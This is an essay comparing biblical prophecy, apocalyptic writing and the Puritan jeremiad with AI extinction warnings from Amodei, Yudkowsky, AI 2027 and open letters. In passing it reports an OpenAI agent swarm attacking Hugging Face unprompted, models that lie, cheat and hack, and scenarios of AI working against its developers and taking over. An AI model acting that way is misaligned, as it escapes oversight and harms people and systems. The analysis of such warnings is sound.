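4 Ezra makes the same distinction. No one can change the date of the end, but each person fights a contest in which he can win or lose life, and Uriel quotes Moses telling the people to choose life (7:127–129). Ezra is told to use the remaining time to put his house in order, reprove his people and comfort the lowly (14:13).

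Bible Odyssey's *Apocalyptic Thought after Revelation* describes the same appeal among later Christians. The expectation of the end consoled people facing persecution or death. It often attracted marginal groups who saw themselves as in conflict with the powers of the world, though larger and more established groups held it too.

So the writers of Daniel and 4 Ezra are fatalists about the end of the age, but not about the reader's own fate.

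### Buber's contrast

The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who translated the Hebrew Bible into German, thought that prophets and apocalyptic writers differed in more than style. In *Paths in Utopia* (1949), he distinguished two basic forms of eschatology (beliefs about the final state of the world), the prophetic and the apocalyptic. He returned to them in a 1954 essay, published in an American journal as *Prophecy, Apocalyptic, and the Historical Hour* (1957).

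In apocalyptic writing, God has fixed the whole process of redemption from eternity, down to its hour. Friedman, in *The Faith of the Bible*, a chapter on Buber's reading of scripture, compares this future to a past that has not happened yet. The true prophets, as Buber understood them, had no interest in such a future. They made predictions so that people in the present might turn back to God.

The prophet regards everyone he addresses as able to help prepare redemption by what they decide and do, and nobody can say beforehand how much difference a given person will make. In apocalyptic writing, human beings are "only used as tools" for a process that would reach the same end in any case.

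The third difference is in how each treats the person addressed. A prophet confronts people with a decision, whereas an apocalyptic writer may reveal the plan and their place in it but does not ask them to decide how it turns out. In the later essay, Buber connected this with how the message is delivered. The prophet speaks to people who are there to answer him, while the apocalyptic writer writes a book. Daniel's angel even tells him to seal his book until the time of the end (12:4).

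Buber's contrast rests on his belief that the Bible records a dialogue. In his view, God made people free so that they could answer him, and waits for their answer. Buber preferred prophecy as a way of talking about the future because he thought apocalyptic writers had left this dialogue.

### Why Buber called Marxism apocalyptic

In *Paths in Utopia*, Buber defends the socialists whom Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had dismissed as "utopian" for appealing to reason, justice and the human will instead of the laws of economic development. He uses the contrast between prophecy and apocalyptic to turn the accusation back on Marx and Engels.

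Buber argued that modern people had gradually lost the ability to believe that an act of God would one day put the world right, and had transferred that hope to systems for reorganizing society. Some of the utopian socialists inherited its prophetic form, because they thought people could start building a better society now, through cooperatives and self-governing communities. Marxism inherited mainly the apocalyptic form, though Buber thought it also had a prophetic element that the apocalyptic one had overpowered.

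The resemblance is closest in Marx's view of the individual's role. In 1847 he wrote that once industry had developed far enough, socialist thinkers needed only to describe what was happening before their eyes and "make themselves its instruments". Buber likewise described apocalyptic believers as tools who know their purpose. Marx also expected a sudden change after the revolution, when the state would wither away and compulsion would give way to freedom. Buber found no scientific basis for this leap, and quoted Marxist writers who admitted there was none. He thought that people who spent years obeying a central authority would not become free afterward, and that a movement should use means that resemble its goal.

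Marxist theory held that the revolution would come about through the workers' own struggle, which makes it determinism rather than fatalism. It did not call for passivity, and Marxists were hardly passive. Buber objected that it treated people's decisions only as steps in a process whose direction was already known. He believed that no historical process is necessary in itself, independent of what people decide to do.

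His distrust also had a personal source. Mendes-Flohr (2008), in *The Kingdom of God*, describes Buber's February 1919 visit to the leaders of Bavaria's revolutionary government, who included his closest friend, Gustav Landauer. An assassin killed the head of the government, Kurt Eisner, that month, and counter-revolutionary troops beat Landauer to death about ten weeks later. Buber came to see the revolution as a noble but misguided attempt to hurry the world's redemption. In 1930 he wrote that no politics could be "legitimately messianic". He later finished a novel, *Gog und Magog*, about Hasidic rabbis who pray for Napoleon's wars to bring on the final redemption.

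This is a different fault from the one in *Paths in Utopia*. The rabbis in the novel think they can speed up the end, which Uriel tells Ezra nobody can do. So "apocalyptic" covers both people who believe the hour is fixed and people who try to force it, and the second group must think human action matters a great deal. Both groups look to a single final transformation in place of slow work on the world as it is. Buber can reasonably object to this, but his objection has little bearing on whether a particular end is avoidable.

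### Exceptions on both sides

The texts do not divide neatly into Buber's two forms. In Daniel 4, King Nebuchadnezzar dreams that a heavenly watcher orders a great tree cut down. Daniel tells him that the tree represents him, and that he will live like an animal until he admits that God rules over kingdoms. Daniel calls this "a decree of the Most High" (4:24), but he also advises the king to give up his sins and show mercy to the oppressed, so that his prosperity may last longer (4:27). The decree takes effect a year later, while Nebuchadnezzar is boasting about his city (4:29–33).

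So even a "decree" can leave room for a change of course. But chapter 4 is about one man's humiliation, and it belongs to the stories in the first half of the book, which most scholars think are older than the visions. In chapter 5, Daniel gives no such advice to a later ruler, Belshazzar, who dies that night (5:30). He gives none to the king of chapter 11 either.

The book of Revelation, a Christian apocalypse from the late first century CE, opens with letters from Christ to seven churches in what is now western Turkey. Most contain conditional warnings. The church at Ephesus will lose its place unless it repents (2:5), and some members of the church at Thyatira face great distress "unless they repent" (2:22). The church at Smyrna, which has done nothing wrong, is told only that some members will go to prison and that they should be faithful until death (2:10).

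These warnings fit Buber's description of prophecy, yet they introduce visions of "what must soon take place" (1:1). The two are compatible because the condition applies to each church, not to the end of the world. Ephesus can keep its place by repenting, but the letters contain no promise that repentance will prevent the plagues that follow. John reports that survivors of the plagues refused to repent (9:20–21), which suggests that they could have, but he does not say what would have happened if they had.

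Some prophets, however, announce a fixed doom, as Amos does in his vision of the summer fruit. According to Friedman, Buber held that even an unconditional announcement of disaster contained a hidden alternative. In this view, the announcement drove the people to despair, which moved them to turn to God, and this saved them.

Chisholm and Houston think the hearers supply a missing condition or plead for a pardon, whereas Buber thinks hopelessness itself brings about the change. It may do so in some people, but the Judeans who told Jeremiah that it was "hopeless" went on as before. Another problem is that if every unconditional prophecy hides an alternative, no prophecy could count as evidence against Buber's contrast. It makes more sense to treat his two forms as ideal types, which particular passages fit more or less closely.

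Buber's account of the origins of the two forms is doubtful for a similar reason. He traced prophecy to Israel and apocalyptic writing to ancient Persia. Persia may well have influenced apocalyptic writing, but Daniel 9 is presented as an explanation of a passage in Jeremiah, and its writer evidently saw himself as continuing the prophets' work.

### Other objections to Buber

Wycoff (2021), in *Between Prophecy and Apocalypse*, points out that Buber's contrast is a theological version of Engels's distinction between utopian and scientific socialism, except that Buber favors the side Engels rejected. This explains why Buber treats the apocalyptic side so harshly. He was using it to name what he thought was wrong with Marxism, and was not trying to be fair to the readers of Daniel.

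Wycoff's main criticism starts from the letters of Walter Benjamin, a German-Jewish critic who had disliked Buber's politics since Buber supported Germany in the First World War. Benjamin objected to the nationalism in Buber's idea of Jewish identity. Wycoff finds this nationalism even more troubling alongside Buber's view that history has a goal, because Buber saw socialist cooperatives, especially the kibbutzim of Jewish Palestine, as groundwork for the redemption of the world. A nation that believes this about its own settlements may find it hard to listen to anyone who opposes them.

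The criticism is serious for Buber's politics, but it does less to weaken his contrast between prophecy and apocalyptic writing. Someone can believe that history has a goal without believing that it will be reached, and Buber insisted that people could fail. The criticism does show that a prophetic speaker can be as sure of his own side's importance as any apocalyptic writer.

According to *Martin Buber as Interpreter of the Bible* (Millen, 1984), Buber thinks a prophet's meeting with God gives him a sense of presence and direction but no instructions. Millen objects that Jewish tradition considers instruction just as essential. A conditional warning needs some instruction, since its hearers must know which course to abandon. On Buber's account, Jeremiah's advice to Zedekiah to surrender would have to be the prophet's own expression of what he had experienced, which leaves it unclear how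 much authority the "if" in such a warning has.

It is also debatable whether "apocalyptic" is the right word for a secular movement. Scholars who look for apocalyptic ideas in secular writers can easily find them where there are none. *Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* proposes studying only secular thinkers who explicitly mention religious apocalyptic thought and its appeal. By that test, Buber's case against Marx is weak, because it rests mostly on structural similarity. Engels meets the test better, because he wrote admiringly of Thomas Müntzer, a radical preacher of the 1520s who believed he was living in the last days.

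*Socialism With Freedom*, Commentary's review of the book at the time, called Buber's criticism of Marxism "both fair and acute" but faulted him for barely hinting at how horrible the Soviet state had become.

Some writers reject Buber's low opinion of apocalyptic politics. *The Apocalypse from Below* (Davidson, 2024) defends political movements that invoke the apocalypse, especially climate activism. But climate activists generally describe a catastrophe to stop it, so they are closer to Buber's prophets than to the writer of Daniel.

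### Ends that believers can postpone or avert

In *Avertive Apocalypticism*, the folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011) calls beliefs of this mixed kind avertive apocalypticism. They predict imminent worldly destruction but hold that believers can avert or forestall it through specific spiritual or ritual actions. The opposite, non-avertive or unconditional apocalypticism, holds that the catastrophe is inevitable. Wojcik calls this second kind fatalistic, without meaning it as an insult, and considers it much more common.

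In a 1997 book, Wojcik used the term "conditional apocalypticism" for the beliefs he now calls avertive. He adds a narrower term, avertive millennialism, for cases in which the actions meant to avert catastrophe are also supposed to bring about a perfect age. The historian Richard Landes calls avertive beliefs "Ninevite apocalyptic", after the city in Jonah, or simply "prophetic". Scholars can therefore disagree about whether to call a belief apocalyptic or prophetic while agreeing about what the believers think.

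Two modern American examples show the difference. Dispensationalists, an influential group among evangelical Protestants, believe that God has fixed the events of the last days in advance. They regard attempts to prevent the catastrophe by promoting peace in the Middle East as hopeless, and often as a denial of God's plan. The followers of Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in New York who died in 1995, expected a comet and a third world war to kill three-quarters of humanity. But they believed that prayer, penance and a return to traditional Catholicism could hold off the disaster, unless the world's sin passed a certain point.

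Both groups see growing wickedness as a sign of the end. Dispensationalists think it only shows how near the end is, so reducing it would not delay the end, whereas Lueken's followers think wickedness causes the disaster, so reducing it would lessen the danger.

Wojcik concludes that in most of the avertive beliefs he studies, people can avert disaster only as part of a larger plan. Lueken's followers, for example, thought that people could avert the disaster only by doing what God had prescribed, and only if God then permitted the world to survive. Wojcik also includes secular warnings that involve no such plan, such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which argued that a nuclear war would end civilization and that disarmament could prevent it.

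People can also believe that a disaster is avoidable without expecting anyone to avoid it. In messages that UFO believers attributed to a space commander called Ashtar, humanity could still save itself by laying down its arms, but the chance was shrinking daily and humanity showed no sign of disarming. His followers drew comfort from the promise that spaceships would rescue a chosen few.

In the years before 1990, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, a new religious movement based in Montana, chanted to ward off a Soviet nuclear attack and built fallout shelters in case the chanting failed. Some Seventh-day Adventists, by contrast, believe that the end is certain but that its date can move. Wojcik cites research on their efforts to delay events that they expect to precede Christ's return, such as a law requiring Sunday worship. They wanted more time to preach that the end was near.

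### Two separate questions

Buber's contrast runs together the question of whether the end is fixed and the question of what the audience can do. He assumed that if God had fixed the end, the people addressed could only be tools. The cases above don't bear this out:

| Text or group | Is the end fixed? | What can the audience do? |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel 11–12 | Yes, including its date | Stay loyal, endure and understand |
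| The letters in Revelation | Yes, but each church's place in it is not | Repent, or remain faithful |
| Some Seventh-day Adventists | Yes, but its date can move | Delay it and preach in the meantime |
| Veronica Lueken's followers | No, unless sin passes a certain point | Pray, do penance and return to tradition |

A person who believes that a disaster is certain can still prepare for it, help others through it, delay it or make it less severe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable, for example, may still work to make it less dangerous. A disaster may also be avoidable even though the person hearing about it can do nothing to prevent it, because someone else makes the decision.

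Jeremiah dealt with both situations during the last siege of Jerusalem. He told the people that the Babylonians would certainly take the city, and that anyone who stayed would die but anyone who went over to the enemy would live (38:2–3). The residents could not prevent the city's fall, but each could try to survive it. Only Zedekiah could keep the city from burning, by accepting Jeremiah's offer. He ordered Jeremiah to tell nobody about their conversation (38:24), so the residents did not learn that the burning could still be prevented.

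## The American jeremiad, and warnings from companies that build AI

A jeremiad, named after the prophet Jeremiah, is a speech or text that laments a community's decline from its calling, threatens punishment and urges the community to return to it. Puritan ministers made the jeremiad a regular part of public life in seventeenth-century New England. Each year, on the day Massachusetts elected its officers, a minister preached to the colony's leaders, and from the 1660s he usually told them that the colony was failing God. Later Americans used the same pattern for causes that had little to do with the church.

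The speaker of a jeremiad belongs to the community he accuses and wants it to succeed. The form is therefore a useful comparison for warnings from people who run AI companies, since they also warn of disaster and want the work to continue.

### Danforth's sermon of 1670

On 11 May 1670, Samuel Danforth, pastor of Roxbury, preached *A Brief Recognition of New-Englands Errand into the Wilderness*. He took his text from Matthew 11, where Jesus asks the crowds what they had gone into the desert to see. They had gone to hear John the Baptist and had soon tired of him. Danforth asked the same question of colonists who had crossed the Atlantic.

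Danforth first reminds the New England colonists of their calling. They had declared before God that they left England to worship as the Bible directs, without human additions. Other colonists had crossed the Atlantic too, so he thinks New England's preachers and worship set it apart, rather than the voyage. In the early years, as he tells it, people fitted their business around sermons and went over them again at home with their children and servants.

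Then Danforth turns to the decline, asking whether anyone present remembers the churches in their first glory, and how the churches look to them now. He says people still pray and take the sacraments, but out of habit, with their minds on other things, while pride, greed and drunkenness spread. He blames a loss of faith above all, and then worldly ambition. He compares his hearers with the Jews who returned from Babylon to rebuild the temple but put the work off for over forty years while they built themselves fine houses.

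The threat is partly a list of things that have already happened. Blight has ruined the crops for seven years, and there have been droughts, floods, comets and earthquakes. Many of the colony's best ministers have died, and Danforth asks whether God is removing them to clear a path for his anger. He fears that worse will follow, with congregations scattered and nobody left to preach, but he never says the colony will fall.

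Finally Danforth calls for a return, in words taken from the letter to Ephesus in Revelation: "remember whence we are fallen, and repent, and do our first works". He spends his last pages answering the excuses of imagined hearers, who object that they are too weak, that the harvests keep failing, that enemies are plotting and that the colony's wound is incurable. He replies that no case is desperate once Christ takes it in hand. The Judeans had used "hopeless" to dismiss Jeremiah, and Danforth seems to have expected the same reply and answered it in advance.

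He never suggests that the colony was a mistake or that anyone should go home. He promises that if the people attend to their errand, Christ will feed and protect them. The sermon leaves out the harsh side of that errand. In his preface to the printed edition, Thomas Shepard warned readers against abandoning the founders' belief that magistrates should enforce religion. Massachusetts had banished people who disagreed, and some of them might have doubted that its errand deserved saving.

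### Why the lament did not end the errand

In *Errand Into the Wilderness*, the historian Perry Miller (1953) wonders why the children of determined founders spent so much effort condemning themselves. He describes a church synod of 1679 that sorted the colony's sins under twelve headings, including extravagant dress, sleeping through sermons and lying to customers. By the end of the century preachers were using the list as a handbook, choosing a verse from Isaiah or Jeremiah, working through the headings and adding any new vices.

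Miller found it oddly cheering to read many of these sermons together. He concluded that they "do not discourage but actually encourage the community to persist" in the conduct they denounce. He compared calling for reform that never came to making a token payment on a debt. People who had sat through the denunciation felt they had met part of their obligation and could go back to trading and buying land.

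He also thought the ministers were troubled by something they did not fully recognize. The founders had meant to build a model of church and state that England would copy. In the 1640s the English Puritans won power, but many of them chose religious toleration. Thirteen of their ministers wrote to Massachusetts in 1645 that its law banishing Anabaptists was an embarrassment. The colony had built its model, but England no longer looked to it as an example, so the founders' children no longer knew what their errand was.

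Miller infers the token payment from the sermons and from the fact that the conduct continued. But the conduct might instead have continued because the sermons failed to move anyone, and we cannot tell from the sermons what listeners felt afterward.

Sacvan Bercovitch, a literary scholar, answered Miller in *The American Jeremiad* (1978). He agreed that the sermons were not despairing, but he found confidence beneath them instead of the anxiety Miller saw. The Puritans believed that God punished them as a father corrects his children, so each failed harvest was also evidence that New England was still chosen. On this reading, the preachers reaffirmed New England's mission even when they seemed to doubt it. Danforth's sermon fits well, since his list of disasters leads straight to a promise of protection.

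Bercovitch followed the form into the nineteenth century, when "America" had taken the place of New England. He argued that it had become a ritual of national agreement. Critics who accused the country of betraying its ideals had already accepted those ideals, and so rarely asked whether it needed different ones. One weakness of this argument is that a reader determined to find agreement can find it in almost any protest. Buber's claim that every prophecy of certain doom hides an alternative has the same weakness. But Bercovitch did identify a case that the formula "if A, then disaster" leaves out, in which a speaker sincerely warns of disaster without questioning the main project, because the condition concerns only how people carry it out.

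### A jeremiad with a bill attached

In *The African American Jeremiad*, first published in 1990 under a slightly different title, the historian David Howard-Pitney finds a common pattern in speeches by black leaders from Frederick Douglass to Martin Luther King Jr. The speaker recalls the nation's promise, condemns the nation for failing to keep it, and predicts that the nation will yet do so.

Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave the best-known example in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He praised the men who signed the Declaration of Independence, told his mostly white audience that the holiday was theirs and not his, and warned that slavery endangered the republic. He ended by saying that he did not despair of the country. King followed a similar pattern in Washington in 1963. He described the nation's founding documents as a promissory note on which the country had defaulted,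 warned of continuing unrest until black citizens had their rights, and then described his dream.

Both men appealed to the founders, as Bercovitch could point out, but they spoke for people whom the founders' arrangements had excluded, and anyone could check whether their remedies had been carried out. The country could satisfy Douglass only by freeing enslaved people, not by feeling sorry on a fast day. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act less than a year after King's speech, but the speech was one of many causes, including years of organizing and the assassination of President Kennedy. A jeremiad can therefore accompany real change, but this case doesn't show how much it contributed.

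The form also depends on the speaker's faith in the audience. W. E. B. Du Bois, another of Howard-Pitney's subjects, spent decades appealing to American ideals, lost hope in them, and moved to Ghana in 1961. It is more useful to compare jeremiads by what hearers would have to give up than by how severe they sound. Danforth's colonists had to give up some luxury and distraction, whereas King's white audience in the South had to give up segregation.

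### Amodei's essays as jeremiads

Dario Amodei published four long essays in 2026 that combine great promises for AI with warnings about it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) appeared in January, *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November.

| Essay | Promise | Threat | Who is called | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
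| January | A civilization that survives its "adolescence" | AI seizes power, autocrats use it for repression, or individuals make bioweapons | Companies, governments and citizens | Voluntary safeguards and limited laws |
| June | Faster medicine and economic growth | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, loss of control and lasting unemployment | Mainly US policymakers | Compulsory tests, and power to block dangerous models |
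| September | Cures for most major diseases in five to ten years | AI agents that could take over the internet, and greater damage later | AI companies, then governments, including authoritarian ones | Slower progress, with outside evaluators inside the companies |
| November | Advances in medicine and science, and less poverty | Misuse and loss of control | Lawmakers, with Anthropic acting first | Laws that include speed limits on AI development |

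The warnings are conditional throughout. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized the January essay as predicting civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention", and Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reported that Amodei considers disaster plausible but not inevitable. In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe, because the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. Yudkowsky wanted the same distinction when he asked for "action-conditional doom", although he and Amodei disagree about which actions would be enough.

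In January Amodei described humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", referring to the arrival of very powerful AI. He left open whether people would come through it safely. So he treats the arrival of the technology as inevitable but disaster as avoidable, and the remedies he considers are mostly ways of building AI.

These remedies became more demanding during the year. In January, according to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*, Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, discussed slowing AI down and cited "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they could not. By September, Amodei thought companies had to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared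 that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he said, models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can lie, cheat and hack, so he thinks an extra year or two of study would be valuable. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he would spend the time on, including alignment, testing, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

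Slowing AI development is different from stopping it, and Amodei still opposed stopping in November. He argued that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, would decide whether that condition had been met.

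The essays share a calling, a threat and a call to action with Danforth's sermon, but they contain hardly any of its fourth part, decline, because Amodei places the golden age in the future rather than the past. He explains the calling partly through his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His call to action returns to Anthropic's founding idea of a "race to the top", in which careful companies push their rivals to be careful too. He wrote in November that this idea "remains the same today". He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes, then says that its record supports the overall strategy. In January he directed his sharpest criticism at "the least responsible players", meaning other companies, whereas Danforth accused his own listeners.

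Bercovitch's account fits these essays better than Miller's. Like Bercovitch's Puritans, Amodei treats danger as a reason to renew the mission and carry it out more carefully. Miller saw such warnings as token gestures that relieve guilt, but within a year Amodei moved from supporting limited rules to supporting legal speed limits, and his company delayed its own next model. People who only want to relieve their guilt have little reason to keep taking stronger measures.

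Critics have attacked the essays for opposite reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks the January essay is too mild. He reads it as an admission that AI might kill everyone, combined with advice not to say so too plainly or ask for anything too costly. This is a serious objection by Howard-Pitney's standard, since people who expect extinction might reasonably demand more than transparency laws.

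In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that Amodei should manage it. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors that it could eventually reach a market of $30 trillion. Quartz similarly read the January essay as partly a "positioning statement" for the company.

Amodei's proposal drew mixed responses. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but expected research to continue at the same speed, with companies perhaps withholding new abilities from the public. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that President Trump refused to slow down and that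 China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's plan depends on cooperation between governments, so these last two responses matter more than the executives' support.

### The charge that doom sells the technology

Some critics think extinction warnings help the AI industry even when the speaker is sincere. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, collects several versions of this argument in *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, published by Religion News Service.

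In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accuse some of the people who sign statements about extinction of running a con. They argue that saying a machine could destroy humanity makes it sound very powerful, which attracts investment to the signatories' companies or research centres. They name Musk, Altman and Malo Bourgon, who heads the non-profit research institute that Yudkowsky founded. They summarise their view as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", but accept that other signatories are genuinely worried.

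The science writer Adam Becker considers most technology experts who invoke films like *The Terminator* to be grifters. But he argues that even sincere warnings, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, serve the same interests as promises that superintelligence will solve every problem, and that both encourage the public to see AI as an almost supernatural force.

Johnson adds that people who think superintelligence is inevitable, and could be fatal in the wrong hands, have a reason to make sure it ends up in the right ones, which usually means their own. He points out that talk of AI doom, like much religious talk of the end, tends to have an "if" clause. Humanity escapes if engineers align the AI, much as believers escape if they are faithful. His "boosters" therefore conclude from the danger that more money should be spent on AI, including on alignment.

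This describes one kind of conditional warning well, but not all of them. A warning that disaster will follow unless careful people build a technology encourages those people to build it. But if the warning is that disaster will follow if anyone builds it, as in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it gives nobody a reason to build and implies that people can refuse the technology. Johnson's point about inevitability applies much better to Amodei's "inevitable" rite of passage than to their book.

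Johnson also mentions a Super Bowl advertisement in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, killing him in several ways. Amazon evidently did not think this would put customers off. But the advertisement is a joke about a household gadget, so it is weak evidence of how people react to a serious warning.

### Did Jonah make people more devoted?

Johnson compares Yudkowsky with Jonah and says that Jonah's prediction of people's destruction only made them more devoted. This is partly true, since the Ninevites do become devoted to the God who is threatening them.

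When Jonah warns them, the people of Nineveh give up the violence that caused the threat. The complaint about AI warnings is that listeners carry on with the dangerous project and become more devoted to it. For the parallel to work, Nineveh would have had to respond to Jonah with more violence. Jonah also hoped for the disaster, whereas Yudkowsky is trying to prevent one.

Jonah is therefore a poor example for Johnson's argument. Miller's Puritans would have suited it much better, because they listened to threats of ruin year after year, apparently with some satisfaction, and kept trading.

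### Companies that began in fear

The best evidence for the charge is that fear of AI helped create AI companies. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. It is more convincing than a press release because it was private, but Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and might fund the project.

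In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky's writing had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a man who wanted the opposite, but as one of OpenAI's founders he knew why they had started it.

Amodei tells a similar story about Anthropic. He concluded that AI's risks depended on how people built it, so he planned for a careful company to change how the others behaved. He believes Anthropic's existence has lowered the overall risk. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe a world without Anthropic. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

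Founders have reasons to remember themselves as worried rather than ambitious, so these accounts may exaggerate the role of fear. But in each account, the founder thought that others would build powerful AI regardless, and concluded that a better group should take part. If the founders had believed that someone could stop it, their fear would have been a reason to stay out.

Johnson's older example is less convincing. Johnson says that Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which a telephone network becomes conscious and destroys humanity, inspired Tim Berners-Lee to create the internet. Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, which runs on the internet, and he could have enjoyed the story without fear motivating his work.

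### Warners with nothing to sell

The accusation of self-interest does not fit many of the people who issue these warnings. Hinton and Coxon gave up jobs at companies that build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do sell a book, but they want governments to ban superintelligence, the product their warnings supposedly advertise to investors.

People who still work for AI companies are harder to judge. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list posted by the user akrolsmir, counts 267 people who signed anonymously and so gained no personal publicity, though they could still own shares. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported the objection that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could,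 in theory, stop themselves. The companies usually answer that if one of them stops alone, it loses its place to a rival, which is a reasonable argument for common rules but also a convenient one for anyone who would rather not stop.

None of this answers Becker's claim that even honest warnings help the industry. The effects of such warnings have so far been mixed. Fear helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also led members of Congress to demand new rules and Sanders to propose a ban. Bender and Hanna, like Whittaker and Zuboff, want people to ignore predictions of both utopia and extinction and focus on what AI companies are already doing. Their advice is sensible if the danger is imaginary, but if it is real, following the advice means ignoring a true warning because of who benefits from it.

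Companies can also show they are serious by accepting losses, as several did when they paused or delayed work in 2026. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission, though this is the company's own account. A well-publicized delay may also persuade investors that a company's models are powerful and its managers are responsible. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a decision cost more than it earned.

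Support for binding rules is somewhat better evidence, because a company cannot abandon a law that becomes inconvenient. The regulation Amodei proposed in June would let the government block Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'. Opponents suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, because established companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than newcomers. The proposal would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would exempt small developers but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

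## Which form AI extinction warnings take

Three questions clarify what an AI extinction warning claims: does the speaker state a condition (something people must do or stop doing to escape the disaster), who could meet it, and does the speaker expect them to? The answers vary widely across eight texts published between March 2023 and September 2026.

### Is a condition stated?

The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", but they did not predict extinction. Their condition is a rule that developers should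 build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

Yudkowsky thought the signatories were asking for far too little. He replied a week later in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, in which he wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". In another passage, which the technology site Slashdot (2023) reprinted, he wrote, "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." By "this" he means building AI smarter than people in anything like present circumstances. Both warnings are conditional, but they predict the outcome without a qualifier such as "probably".

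In May 2023 Hinton, Altman and many others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The warning isn't conditional, because it doesn't identify a course of action that would lead to extinction. It isn't fatalistic either, because it assumes that people can reduce the risk. But it doesn't specify whether they should stop building AI, build it more carefully or do something else. Hinton, who had left the industry, and Altman, who stayed in it, could both sign the statement because it was so vague.

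In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the title's warning only to superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding, which leaves open that people might one day learn to build it safely. The word "anyone" means that a careful company or a democratic government would fare no better than a reckless one.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the same year, makes the condition part of its plot. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. In the autumn of 2027, its researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them. With a Chinese rival close behind, the people in charge must decide whether to slow down or race on, and the story gives an ending for each choice. If they race on, AI eventually kills everyone. If they slow down, people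 survive, but a small group controls superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, call this an "irreversible concentration of power". Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that the second ending also assumes good luck with alignment, so slowing down isn't enough by itself to save people.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Conditional warnings usually describe a course that leads to disaster, but the signatories specified what must happen before anyone may take that course.

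The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 were more cautious. Their letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes a "real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, but it does not mention extinction.

Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilization or one above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also noted that "emerging risks" could mean either AI agents that break into other companies' computers or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately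 ambiguous, but defends it because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of September 2026, Christiano warns about superintelligence without better alignment. He "expect[s]" a permanent loss of control, after which most people "could" die. The verbs suggest he is much surer of the loss of control than of the deaths.

### Who could meet it?

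The pause letter called on every AI company to stop at once, publicly and in a way that others could verify. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

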